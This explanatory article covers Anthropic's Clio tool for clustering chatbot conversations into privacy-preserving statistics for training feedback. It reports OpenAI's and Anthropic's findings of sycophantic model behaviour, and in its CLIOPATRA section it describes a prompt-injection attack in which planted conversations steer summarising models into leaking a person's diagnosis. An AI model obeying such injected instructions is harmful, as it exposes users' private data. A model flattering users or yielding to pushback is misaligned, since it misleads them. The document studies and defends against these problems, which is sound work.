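# Aggregate, privacy-preserving analysis of chatbot conversations as feedback for training

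## What effects of an assistant does feedback on single conversations miss?

Developers of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude keep changing how their assistants answer, and much of the evidence behind those changes comes from judgements of one reply or one conversation at a time. Some effects of an assistant on people show only across many conversations, users or months. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this kind of analysis. Claude summarises conversations, software groups them, up to millions at a time, and analysts see the groups and their sizes without reading what anyone wrote. A developer could use these statistics to train the next model differently, but how well that works in practice is still unsettled.

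### How developers train an assistant

Training starts with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers train it to do so in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. The company first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

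A great deal then hangs on where the ratings come from. One long-standing source is human comparison, in which an annotator reads a query with two candidate answers and picks the better one. Good comparisons are expensive to collect in quantity, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer people would pick. Its score can then serve as the reward for replies that no annotator has read. The classical statistical form is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y) and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

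P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' actual choices, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Only the differences matter, since adding the same number to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a preference model as a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measurement. A high score means annotators would probably pick this reply over the alternatives, but all of the replies could still be bad for the person who asked.

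Developers now also grade replies against a written document. In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants, and said that Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI trains its models to follow a similar document, the Model Spec, and evaluates them against it, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In one of OpenAI's test cases, the assistant is instructed to always answer with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user asks for three. An automated grader (a language model that does the scoring in place of a person) checks whether the reply contains only one haiku. This case comes from an evaluation suite, but a grader used in training also judges a single reply to a single prompt.

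Users also supply ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal when it updated its GPT‑4o model.

### What a score for one reply leaves out

Each of these signals is based on a single conversation. The preference model's score r(x, y), for example, is calculated from one prompt x and one reply y. Its inputs don't include what the same person asked in earlier conversations, what many other users were told, or the interests of people the reply discusses.

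Combining many ratings of single conversations does not supply the information each rating lacks. An average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still measures only what users liked at the time. Before releasing its April 2025 update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users and compared aggregate thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The figures looked good and OpenAI released the update, but within days it began withdrawing it because the model was markedly sycophantic, agreeing with and praising users at the expense of candour. OpenAI thinks the thumbs data probably contributed, since users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

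That episode is limited evidence, though, because better judgement of single conversations could have caught the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt from ordinary chats that the model was slightly off, but the company's deployment process had no sycophancy test that might have confirmed it. Other effects can't be detected from one conversation, however carefully someone reads it.

Grading single conversations can take some account of effects on the whole population if graders work from a written specification that covers them. In *Claude's Constitution*, for example, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to treat its response as closer to a policy than to an individual choice. A grader using this text can mark down a reply that pushes an opinion. This works where the developer already knows which feature of a reply does the damage.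 Someone still has to discover that feature and later check that penalising it changed anything for users, and neither can be done from the graded reply. Anthropic and OpenAI both more or less concede this. Anthropic says Claude should follow its more specific guidelines partly because the company can see patterns "that individual conversations may not reveal", and OpenAI writes that real use contains edge cases that show up only at scale.

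### Four kinds of missed effect

**Small shifts across many users.** Suppose a city is about to vote on a tram line, and thousands of residents ask an assistant about it. The assistant tends to put the construction costs in its first paragraph and the passenger forecasts in its fourth. Every answer is accurate and most residents find theirs helpful, yet support for the tram falls very slightly among those who asked. A newspaper columnist with the same habit would reach fewer residents and face rival columnists. Anthropic's constitution argues that because Claude talks with a large number of people at once, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

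Feedback on single conversations misses effects that build up in one user over months. A trainee bookkeeper might ask an assistant to find the errors in her accounts every Friday and, after eight months, no longer be able to find them herself. A grader who looked at any one of those conversations would see a correct answer to a reasonable request. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that something similar can happen to beliefs and values. A single distortion may look innocuous, but a person who acts on it ends up in circumstances that reflect it, and makes the next decision from there. They could not test this by following users over time, because privacy restrictions limited their study to single transcripts. They also point out that most preference datasets record short-term preferences. Users' immediate approval may even be misleading, since the conversations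 the study flagged as risky received thumbs-up at above-baseline rates.

**Effects on people outside the conversation.** For example, a man describes a quarrel with his sister over a loan. The assistant agrees that she has behaved badly and drafts a cold message, which he sends and rates highly. The sister, who remembers the loan differently, can't rate the conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong based only on the user's account. A careful grader could notice that the assistant had heard only one side, but not what happened to the sister. Other harms can't be detected from a single transcript at all. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that was using Claude to produce search-engine spam, which harms people searching the web. They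 class this sort of coordinated misuse as invisible at the level of the individual conversation.

**Loss of variety across users.** Feedback on single conversations can't show that an assistant gives many users similar replies, because variety is a property of the whole set. Suppose three hundred school-leavers ask for an opening line for a personal essay, and each gets a good one about a grandparent's kitchen. Each opening deserves its high mark, but the marks don't reflect how repetitive the openings are to an admissions officer who reads all three hundred. Reinforcement learning can make this worse. If the kitchen opening scores even slightly above the alternatives, training raises its probability for everyone who asks.

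### How large a group it takes to see a small effect

The tram example shows the statistical side of the problem. Suppose residents rate their support from 0 to 100, their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, and talking to the assistant lowers support by 0.5 points on average.

No single conversation reveals a change of that size. It is one fortieth of the ordinary spread between people, and probably smaller than the difference between one resident's answers on a Monday and a Thursday. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen resident who used the assistant has a 50.7% chance of being less supportive than a randomly chosen resident who did not, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. The shift can still matter in the aggregate. If support centres on 50, it moves about 1% of users across the midpoint, which is 10,000 people for every million who asked, and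 close votes have been decided by smaller margins.

To detect the shift, a researcher could assign users at random to two equal groups, give one group the assistant as it is and the other a version without the habit, and compare average support afterwards. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation, δ is the difference to detect, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level (a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect) and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ). With the numbers above:

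n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 0.5² = 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 0.25 ≈ 25,000

So the trial needs about 50,000 people in total, or 25,000 per group. With 1,000 per group, a respectable size for an academic trial, the random error in the comparison would be about 0.9 points, larger than the effect itself, and the test would detect the shift roughly 9% of the time. Detecting a shift half as large, 0.25 points, takes four times as many people, or 100,000 per group. Asking everyone the same question beforehand reduces the number needed. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, an analysis that adjusts for the earlier ones needs about 9,000 people per group instead of 25,000.

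A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find 50,000 of them. The calculation also requires a belief score for each person and random assignment. These are harder to get, because chat logs do not contain belief scores and ordinary use does not assign people at random.

### The aggregate feedback channel

A population-level effect is an effect on a group of users or a society that can be seen only when many conversations, people or months are examined together. The aggregate feedback channel is the route by which statistics about many deployed conversations lead to a change in a model. It is a loop in which the developer observes a pattern in the statistics, diagnoses what in the assistant's behaviour produces it, changes the model, and measures the same quantity again to see whether it has changed.

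Anthropic has documented going through most of this loop once. In the spring of 2026, it sampled a million Claude conversations and used automated graders to find those in which people wanted personal guidance. Claude had been sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. The researchers looked for a cause and found that users pushed back more often in relationship conversations, and that Claude gave way more often when users pushed back. They then trained new models on invented scenarios based on the kinds of pushback they had seen. In a stress test on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor.

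Sycophancy is a fairly easy case because a grader can recognise it inside one transcript, so the aggregate view mainly added information about where it was concentrated and what triggered it. The final measurement came from a test that replayed parts of older conversations, so it does not show how users of the new model fared. Anthropic says it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many things change between model generations.

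Training directly on users' conversations turns the text of a chat, or the thumbs-up attached to it, into a training example, so each conversation influences the model individually without anyone deciding that it should. With aggregate analysis, the training team receives findings such as the 25% above instead of individual chats. People then decide whether a finding describes a fault and, if so, write new scenarios or rules to correct it. A developer can therefore use aggregate analysis while leaving conversations out of the training data, and Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Anthropic did not train its generative models on user conversations by default. Aggregate analysis provides much less information, perhaps a few dozen numbers where direct training would have millions of examples, and it requires human judgement at every step.

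Aggregate analysis of conversations has three limits as feedback. Privacy protections that keep analysts from reading conversations can also keep them from following one person across months or learning what happened after the chat ended. Harm that takes six months to appear cannot be measured sooner, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Finally, a third factor can confound the results by affecting both chatbot use and the outcome. For example, someone who has just lost a job may talk to an assistant more and also feel worse, without the one causing the other.

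## How does a usage-clustering tool turn conversations into statistics?

Software has to turn many private chats into counts before anyone can say that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations. Tamkin and colleagues published the design of Clio, Anthropic's tool for this, along with most of its prompts. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights, according to a note dated 24 August 2026 on the blog post accompanying their paper. The published details describe the 2024 version, and the current one may differ.

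An invented conversation can show what each step keeps and discards. Ewa Nowicka runs a nine-person bakery in Ludlow, an English market town. She writes to Claude in Polish that her landlord has raised the rent and she has to cut the hours of Tomasz, her weekend baker. Tomasz has epilepsy, and she worries that the stress will set off a seizure. She wants a kind but clear message to send him. Claude drafts one, she asks for changes three times, and she takes the last version.

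### Choosing the conversations

Clio starts from a random sample of conversations. For the 2024 paper, Anthropic sampled from Claude's free and paid consumer plans and left out business customers. Analysts can narrow the sample before clustering. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, they had Claude judge whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, and clustered only the ones that did.

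Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations in two ways, and the choice affects all the resulting percentages. The first method draws conversations at random, which gives short and long chats the same weight. The second draws individual replies at random and keeps one per conversation, which favours long chats. If Clio draws 1% of all replies, a conversation with one reply has a 1% chance of entering the sample, and a conversation with twenty replies has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰). If a tenth of conversations have twenty replies and the rest have one, the long ones make up about two thirds of the sample. The paper's general usage figures come from the first method and its comparison of languages from the second, so the two sets of shares weight long conversations differently.

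### Reducing a transcript to facets

A facet is one attribute of a conversation. A short program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, a model reads the transcript and answers a question about it. In 2024 that model was Claude 3 Haiku, which is small and cheap. The main question was what the user wanted overall, and the answer had to be at most two sentences in English, with no names, places or other proper nouns.

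The tool might record Ewa's conversation as Polish, four turns long, and a request "to draft a message telling an employee that their working hours will be reduced". This leaves out the names, the town, the rent and the text of all four drafts. It also leaves out the employee's epilepsy, because that was not part of what Ewa asked for. An illness is not a proper noun, so a summary that mentioned "an employee with epilepsy" would arguably have followed the prompt's instructions too.

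This step also determines what the statistics can cover. The request summary leaves out how Claude behaved, so if Claude flattered Ewa, or wrongly told her that she could cut the hours without notice, no later stage can recover that. An analyst who wants to track such behavior has to add a facet for it.

### Grouping by meaning

A second model, much smaller than Claude, turns each request summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that serve as coordinates. Developers train such models to place texts with similar meanings near each other, so "reduce an employee's hours" and "tell a waiter he is losing shifts" should land close together even though they share almost no words.

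Clio then runs k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k groups. It looks for the clusters C₁, …, C_k that make this sum as small as possible:

J = Σⱼ Σ_{i ∈ Cⱼ} ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of summary i, μⱼ is the average position of the summaries in cluster j, and ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖² is the squared distance between them. The algorithm starts with k initial centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

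For example, the algorithm can sort four points on a line, at 1, 2, 9 and 10, into two groups, with centres that start at 1 and 2. The first pass puts the point at 1 in one group and the other three points in the second. The second centre moves to the average of its three points, 7, and J is 38. The point at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches groups. Each centre then moves to the average of its new group, and J falls to 1. No step can raise J, but the algorithm can settle on a grouping that isn't the best one, so the result depends partly on where the centres start.

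k-means will return k groups whether or not the data contain any. Tamkin and colleagues write that types of conversation shade into one another without clean gaps, and that k-means nonetheless worked surprisingly well for marking out neighbourhoods. It also puts every conversation somewhere, so an odd one joins whichever cluster is least far away. They raise k with the size of the dataset, up to many thousands, but keep the exact values secret, because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how small to stay.

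If Ewa's summary joins 212 others in a cluster, it counts as one member whether it sits at the centre or the edge.

### Titles, hierarchy and map

At this point a cluster is a set of positions without a name. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words that should fit the first set and not the second. Ewa's cluster has 213 members, so her summary has a 23% chance of being among the 50 that Claude reads. The title might be "Draft difficult messages to staff about hours, pay or dismissal", which doesn't distinguish a cut in hours from a sacking.

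Thousands of titles are still too many to browse, so Clio builds a hierarchy. It embeds the titles and descriptions and uses k-means again to group them into neighbourhoods of about 40, because the full list may be too long for Claude to process at once. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns every cluster to its best-fitting parent, and renames each parent to match its contents. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has 100 in the middle.

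Categories near the top of the hierarchy omit a lot of detail. Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models. One person asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and another asked how to use less graphics-card memory when fine-tuning a language model. Both requests ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

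Analysts see the result as a tree of titles or as a two-dimensional map. To make the map, an algorithm called UMAP reduces the 768 dimensions to two and tries to keep neighbours together. This affects only the display, not the counts. Analysts can colour the map by another facet, such as language, to see where Polish is common. Ewa is now counted as one of 213 in a cluster and as one of the Polish speakers in its language breakdown.

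Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the whole process costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, assuming about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per conversation. Reading and summarising the transcripts accounts for $45.00, writing the cluster titles for $3.75 and building the hierarchy for $0.06. On the same assumptions, asking one more question about each conversation, with a one-word answer, would cost about $33 because Haiku would have to read every conversation again.

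### Four layers of privacy protection

Clio has four safeguards against a private detail reaching the analysts. First, it instructs Claude to leave such details out of the conversation summary. Second, it deletes any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so one person's hundred chats about an unusual hobby do not become a cluster. Third, it again instructs Claude to omit private information when writing the cluster's title and description. Finally, Claude rates each title and description from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.

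The audit defines private information broadly. A score of 1 means that the text could identify an individual, and 2 means that it could identify a particular company, school or community. Text that could only be about a few thousand people gets a 3, the lowest acceptable score. If Ewa's cluster had the title "Cut staff hours at a Ludlow bakery", the audit should reject it, although it names nobody. The score doesn't depend on how sensitive the subject is. One example in the audit prompt describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets a 5, because it could be about anyone.

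To measure the effect, Tamkin and colleagues applied the same scale at three points in a run on 5,000 conversations (a table in the paper lists 25,000 for this test). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first summary, this fell to about 1.5%. Almost all of the finished cluster summaries scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower.

That is a large fall, but the scores came from an automated auditor of the same kind as the fourth layer, so they would also leave out any type of leak that the layer tends to miss. The test also used ordinary traffic, in which nobody was trying to extract anything. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker who plants conversations in the data can get past all the layers. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the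 output. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are difficult to apply to a system that writes free text.

### Open clusters and fixed questions

Clustering is useful when nobody knows what to look for. The 2024 run on a million conversations found groups of people interpreting dreams, asking for crossword hints and getting Claude to count the r's in "strawberry". Anthropic also used clustering after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because its staff did not expect their tests to have covered every way people might misuse that version.

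The size of a cluster is a poor estimate of how common something is, though. Tamkin and colleagues point out that two clusters can describe the same behaviour. A conversation that covers two topics also goes into only one cluster, so Ewa's rent problem isn't counted. Sizes are hard to compare over time too, because each new run draws new boundaries and Claude writes new titles, so a topic can seem to halve when k-means has split it in two.

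To calculate a rate, analysts have a grader answer the same yes-or-no question about every conversation, then divide the number of yeses by the total. The 9% sycophancy figure from Anthropic's study of personal guidance is one such rate. Sampling error is small in large samples. For example, with a true rate of 10% and 250,000 conversations, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 250,000), or 0.06 percentage points. Grader mistakes are a much bigger concern, and adding more conversations does not reduce them. Analysts can also ask the same question every month, which makes rates better for checking whether a change to the model worked, but someone has to think of the question first.

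Ratings and clustering work well together. In one analysis, Claude rated each of 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and Clio averaged the ratings within each cluster. The averages broadly agreed with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers (automated filters for harmful content) flagged the same clusters, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements revealed classifier errors. The classifiers were flagging people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation. Neither an overall average nor a list of clusters without ratings would have revealed these errors.

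By 2026, researchers using the tool were writing their own questions. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May of that year. A researcher might ask, "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" Claude answers the question for every conversation, the tool groups the answers into categories, and the researcher sees the categories and their percentages. Because the answers are open-ended, unexpected categories can still appear. The percentages are sensitive to how the researcher words the question.

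### The spam network and the safety version of the tool

In September 2024, Anthropic found the spam network mentioned earlier, in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but together they formed a conspicuously large cluster in Clio. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it also caught some coordinated abuse that a search for repeated text would have missed because the formats varied.

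Authorised staff treated the cluster only as a lead. They investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. Anthropic says it does not act against accounts automatically based on a cluster.

Safety runs also have weaker privacy protections than research runs. Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results back to individual accounts. If a safety run had included Ewa's chat, those staff could have traced it to her. Safety runs need weaker protections because a ring of four accounts would fall below a minimum size, and staff can't ban an account they can't identify. The claim that nobody reads the conversations therefore holds for the research use of Clio but not for every use.

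### Comparable systems

OpenAI's main published method uses only fixed questions. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards and took one message from each. They excluded deleted chats, closed or banned accounts, and users who were not logged in, had opted out of model training or gave their age as under 18. An internal tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details from each message, and five language-model classifiers then labelled it, using some of the preceding messages as context. The researchers saw only the labels. One label recorded whether the message was for paid work, for example, and another whether the user was asking for information, wanted something done or was just expressing a view.

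Labels chosen from a fixed list are unlikely to leak private information because they contain no free text that could include a name. Clio needs its audit because Claude writes the titles itself. Fixed labels also make trends easy to follow. Chatterji and colleagues used them to report that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

The drawback of fixed categories is that they are coarse. Another study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applied both OpenAI's categories and clustering to conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. OpenAI's category "Seeking Information" included symptom checking, celebrity trivia and legal questions, so a developer worried about medical advice would learn almost nothing from its share of conversations. Clustering produced between 36 and 53 topics per country.

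OpenAI has also linked conversation labels to individual users. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), it ran automated classifiers, without human review, on the conversations of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, then matched the results to the same users' survey answers through a user identifier. Clio's research output has no such link. Creating one would require tracking individuals, at least inside the system.

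In a smaller study cited by Tamkin and colleagues, Suri and colleagues sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 broad categories.

Outsiders can run something close to Clio. *Kura*, from the GitHub user jxnl, is an open-source library that summarises conversations, clusters them with a faster variant of k-means, and builds the hierarchy and the map. It copies the privacy layers less completely. *Using Language Models to make sense of Chat Data* reports that an early version left out the classifier for personal information and most of the original prompts. A company that installs such a tool may get Clio's statistics without all of its safeguards. *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer* (Phylliida, 2025) presents another version, for models that run on one's own machine, with results for about 400,000 conversations. Readers can open individual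 conversations and judge whether each belongs in its cluster, which Anthropic's privacy rules prevent outside researchers from doing with Claude's traffic.

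## Can a person's conversation be recovered from the published summaries?

Privacy researchers call Clio's protections heuristic, because Anthropic has tested them but nobody has proved a limit on what they can let through. Without such a proof, evidence about leaks has to come from people who try to cause them. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say a limit is hard to prove because the tool relies on language models. Claude's ability to remove identifying details depends on the model, so a safeguard that works with one version may fail with the next. The minimum cluster size loosely resembles k-anonymity, an older rule under which each released record must look the same as at least k − 1 others. Free text can break that rule, because a description of 200 conversations may still contain a phrase that appeared in only one of them.

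### An attack with planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues published their CLIOPATRA attack in March 2026 and revised the paper for NeurIPS 2026. In their scenario, an outsider wants to learn one person's diagnosis. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a friend or a public post, and has a list of diseases the person might have. The attacker also knows which models the tool uses and the minimum cluster size. They can open several accounts and read the published summaries, but have no access to Anthropic's servers.

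The attacker writes conversations that resemble the target's, so that the clustering step groups them together. These conversations also contain instructions that steer the summary-writing models towards including the private detail in the published description, a technique called prompt injection. The planted conversations count towards the minimum cluster size, so a cluster can pass that check with only one real person in it.

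The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio that they had built, not Anthropic's live system. They ran the copy on random samples of WildChat, to which they added 100 invented medical conversations as targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these conversations from synthetic patient records covering 47 diseases.

The main test used 1,000 WildChat conversations, and the attacker could decline to answer if it found nothing useful in the summaries. When the copy ran on Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65 of the 100 targets and was right 98.4% of the time. This is the source of the paper's headline figure of up to 65%. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts, the attacker named a disease for 17 targets and was right every time. With Gemma and Llama models, it named a disease for 19 and 20 targets, again with no errors. Sonnet 4.5 could guess the disease from the age,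 gender and symptom alone in 22% of cases, but with no way to tell which guesses were right. On the targets the attacker answered, guessing was right only 16% to 24% of the time.

A detail can leak only if it survives the first summary. In the bakery example, the request summary dropped Tomasz's epilepsy, so no planted conversation could have recovered it. In the experiments, Claude 3 Haiku kept the disease in its summaries of 49 of the 100 medical conversations. Those cases were harder because the request was about the illness, so a summary could hardly avoid mentioning it.

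Clio's final privacy audit did not catch the leaks that Annamalai and colleagues found. They left it out of their main tests, then ran it on 163 clusters from which they had already extracted a disease. It rejected none of the clusters and gave more than half of them the top score. The auditing model's explanations were that ages, genders and symptoms are common and that the text named nobody. This fits the audit's scale, which measures how many people a text could describe, but an attacker who already has a particular person in mind doesn't need the text to single that person out.

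The attack succeeded less often as the dataset grew, because fewer of the planted conversations landed in the target's cluster. In these tests the attacker knew five symptoms, which makes the task easier. With Claude models, the attack recovered the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. At 100,000, all the answers it gave were correct, while guessing was correct for 53% of the same targets.

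Anthropic's published studies are larger still, and they sample from a much bigger pool. Suppose Clio draws 1 conversation in 100. An attacker who needs 50 planted conversations in the sample would have to submit about 5,000, and the target's own conversation would have a 1% chance of being drawn. With the 2% success rate, a single attempt would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of working. Annamalai and colleagues answer that privacy has to hold for everyone in a dataset, including unusual people, and that even a few exposures, if certain, are a serious breach.

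The near-perfect precision also depends on the target's conversation always being in the data. A real attacker wouldn't know whether it was. If the sample left out the target but included another man of the same age with the same complaint, the attacker could confidently attribute that man's diagnosis to the target. I think the experiments are good evidence that several imperfect filters can fail together, but I wouldn't use them to judge the risk to an ordinary Claude user.

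### Leaks without an attacker

A summary can also leak private text by copying it. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tests for this with 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics. About 60% of them contain planted "canaries": fake email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and short unique phrases. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained canaries, and described each cluster by quoting a few examples from it.

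The descriptions of 50 of those 52 clusters each contained at least one canary word for word. But only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries leaked, or 2.8%, because each description quoted so few conversations. Mehta then suppressed every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and removed text that matched the patterns of emails, phone numbers and similar strings. No canary leaked after that, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

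The benchmark does not test Clio, whose prompts ask for a paraphrase. Its result of zero is also less impressive than it looks, because some of the filter's patterns were written to match the canaries. A filter like that would miss a description such as "the only baker in the village with epilepsy". The useful finding is that even a crude size limit removed 41% of the clusters, so a developer looking for rare problems would miss any in those clusters.

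### Anthropic's response and the Imperial College audit

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. By their account, the company replied promptly, questioned how feasible the attack would be, and acknowledged that such attacks pose a risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content in the first summary and the cluster descriptions, and tighter limits on who can use the tool.

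In August 2026, Anthropic released the data from its pilot with outside research groups, together with the results of a privacy audit, which is described in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London received the clusters Anthropic was about to publish, a written threat model (a list of the attackers and harms the system should withstand) and $1,000 in Claude credits. The lab had two weeks to identify a user or otherwise violate the threat model, and did neither.

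The lab did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept phrases specific to that tool. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy breach, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, change how Claude writes descriptions, and run the lab's linking method on future releases. A higher minimum would also make it harder, though not impossible, to plant a cluster.

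Anthropic includes planted conversations in its threat model and considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the effort would be far out of proportion to the reward. It argues that an attacker would not know the research question or the sampling dates, which it publishes only afterwards. The planted conversations would then have to be picked in random sampling, cluster tightly enough, and get past both automated and human review.

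Annamalai and colleagues object that the pilot weakens this argument, because outside researchers know the design of their study in advance and they or their acquaintances could plant conversations to suit it. On the number of conversations required, the paper cites Anthropic's own September 2026 report on misuse for the claim that malicious actors routinely submit conversations on a very large scale.

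I think the objection is partly right. Anthropic's threat model includes a malicious researcher, but separately from the outsider who plants conversations. In that model, the outsider doesn't know the study, and the researcher can only write a harmful question. Someone who both knows the study and plants conversations fits neither description. The audit couldn't have tested for this attacker either, because the Imperial team worked from finished clusters.

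The audit is therefore useful evidence that competent people, given two weeks, could not identify anyone from this release, and few companies have invited outsiders to try. But an attack can fail because it is weak. Liu and colleagues had tried to tell from the output of a simplified copy of Clio whether a sensitive conversation was in the data, and scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Less than a year later, CLIOPATRA extracted diagnoses from a system of the same general design.

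### What differential privacy guarantees

Exact numbers can reveal information that a tool has suppressed. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. The tool suppresses the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that one user was highly frustrated. Differential privacy addresses this by adding enough random noise to prove a limit on how much the published numbers reveal about any one person.

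Let M be an analysis with some randomness in it, let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, and let E be any set of possible outputs. The analysis is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This bound holds whatever an attacker knows and whatever method they use, so it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

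Take the size of Ewa's cluster, which is 213 with her conversation and 212 without it. Somebody who knew about the other 212 could read her presence straight off the exact count. Suppose the tool instead adds a random whole number k, chosen with probability

Pr[k] = (1 − e^−ε) / (1 + e^−ε) · e^(−ε|k|)

With ε = 1, the noise is 0 with probability 46%, +1 or −1 with probability 17% each, and within 3 of zero 97% of the time. The tool publishes 213 with probability 46% if Ewa's conversation is in the data and 17% if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is e¹, or about 2.72, and no other published number gives a larger ratio. An observer who starts out 50% sure that her conversation is in the data can therefore end up at most 73% sure.

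The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε. At ε = 0.1, the same observer can reach at most 52.5% confidence, while at ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, which guarantees almost no protection. Stronger privacy needs more noise. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4 at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1. An error of 14 is trivial in a count of 20,000 but can badly distort a count of 30, so the noise mostly reduces accuracy for rare topics.

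In this example, δ is zero. Some methods need a small positive δ, such as 1 in 100,000, to allow for unlikely outputs whose ratio is too large.

The guarantee also weakens with each additional release from the same conversations. Two releases at ε = 1 add up to ε = 2, and twelve add up to ε = 12. Similarly, if the guarantee covers a single conversation and Ewa has ten in the dataset, the ε for all of her conversations together is ten times larger.

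### Urania: summaries written only from approved keywords

Liu and colleagues at Google found a way to give written summaries this guarantee by withholding the conversations from the model that writes the final text.

The process starts with a list of about 200 permitted keywords. In one version, a model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation. A program then counts how many conversations produced each keyword, adds noise to the count, and keeps only the keywords whose noisy count is above a threshold. A word that came from a single conversation, such as the name of the user's town, is almost never kept. A model then trims the remaining keywords to the final list.

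Urania summarises and embeds conversations much as Clio does, but finds the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means. It then adds noise to the size of every cluster and skips those whose noisy size is below a threshold. The noise can push even an empty cluster over the threshold, in which case Urania gives it random keywords.

For the remaining clusters, a model reads a sample of the conversation summaries and chooses up to five permitted keywords for each. The program counts how often each keyword was chosen, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone. Ewa's conversation might contribute "employment" and "scheduling", but it would have no other influence on the result.

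The proof adds up the privacy losses from the cluster centres, the sizes and the keyword counts. Writing the description adds no privacy loss, because further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken the guarantee. The proof also doesn't depend on any model following its prompt. An instruction hidden in a planted conversation may change the keywords for that conversation, but it can't make the final model repeat text the model never received.

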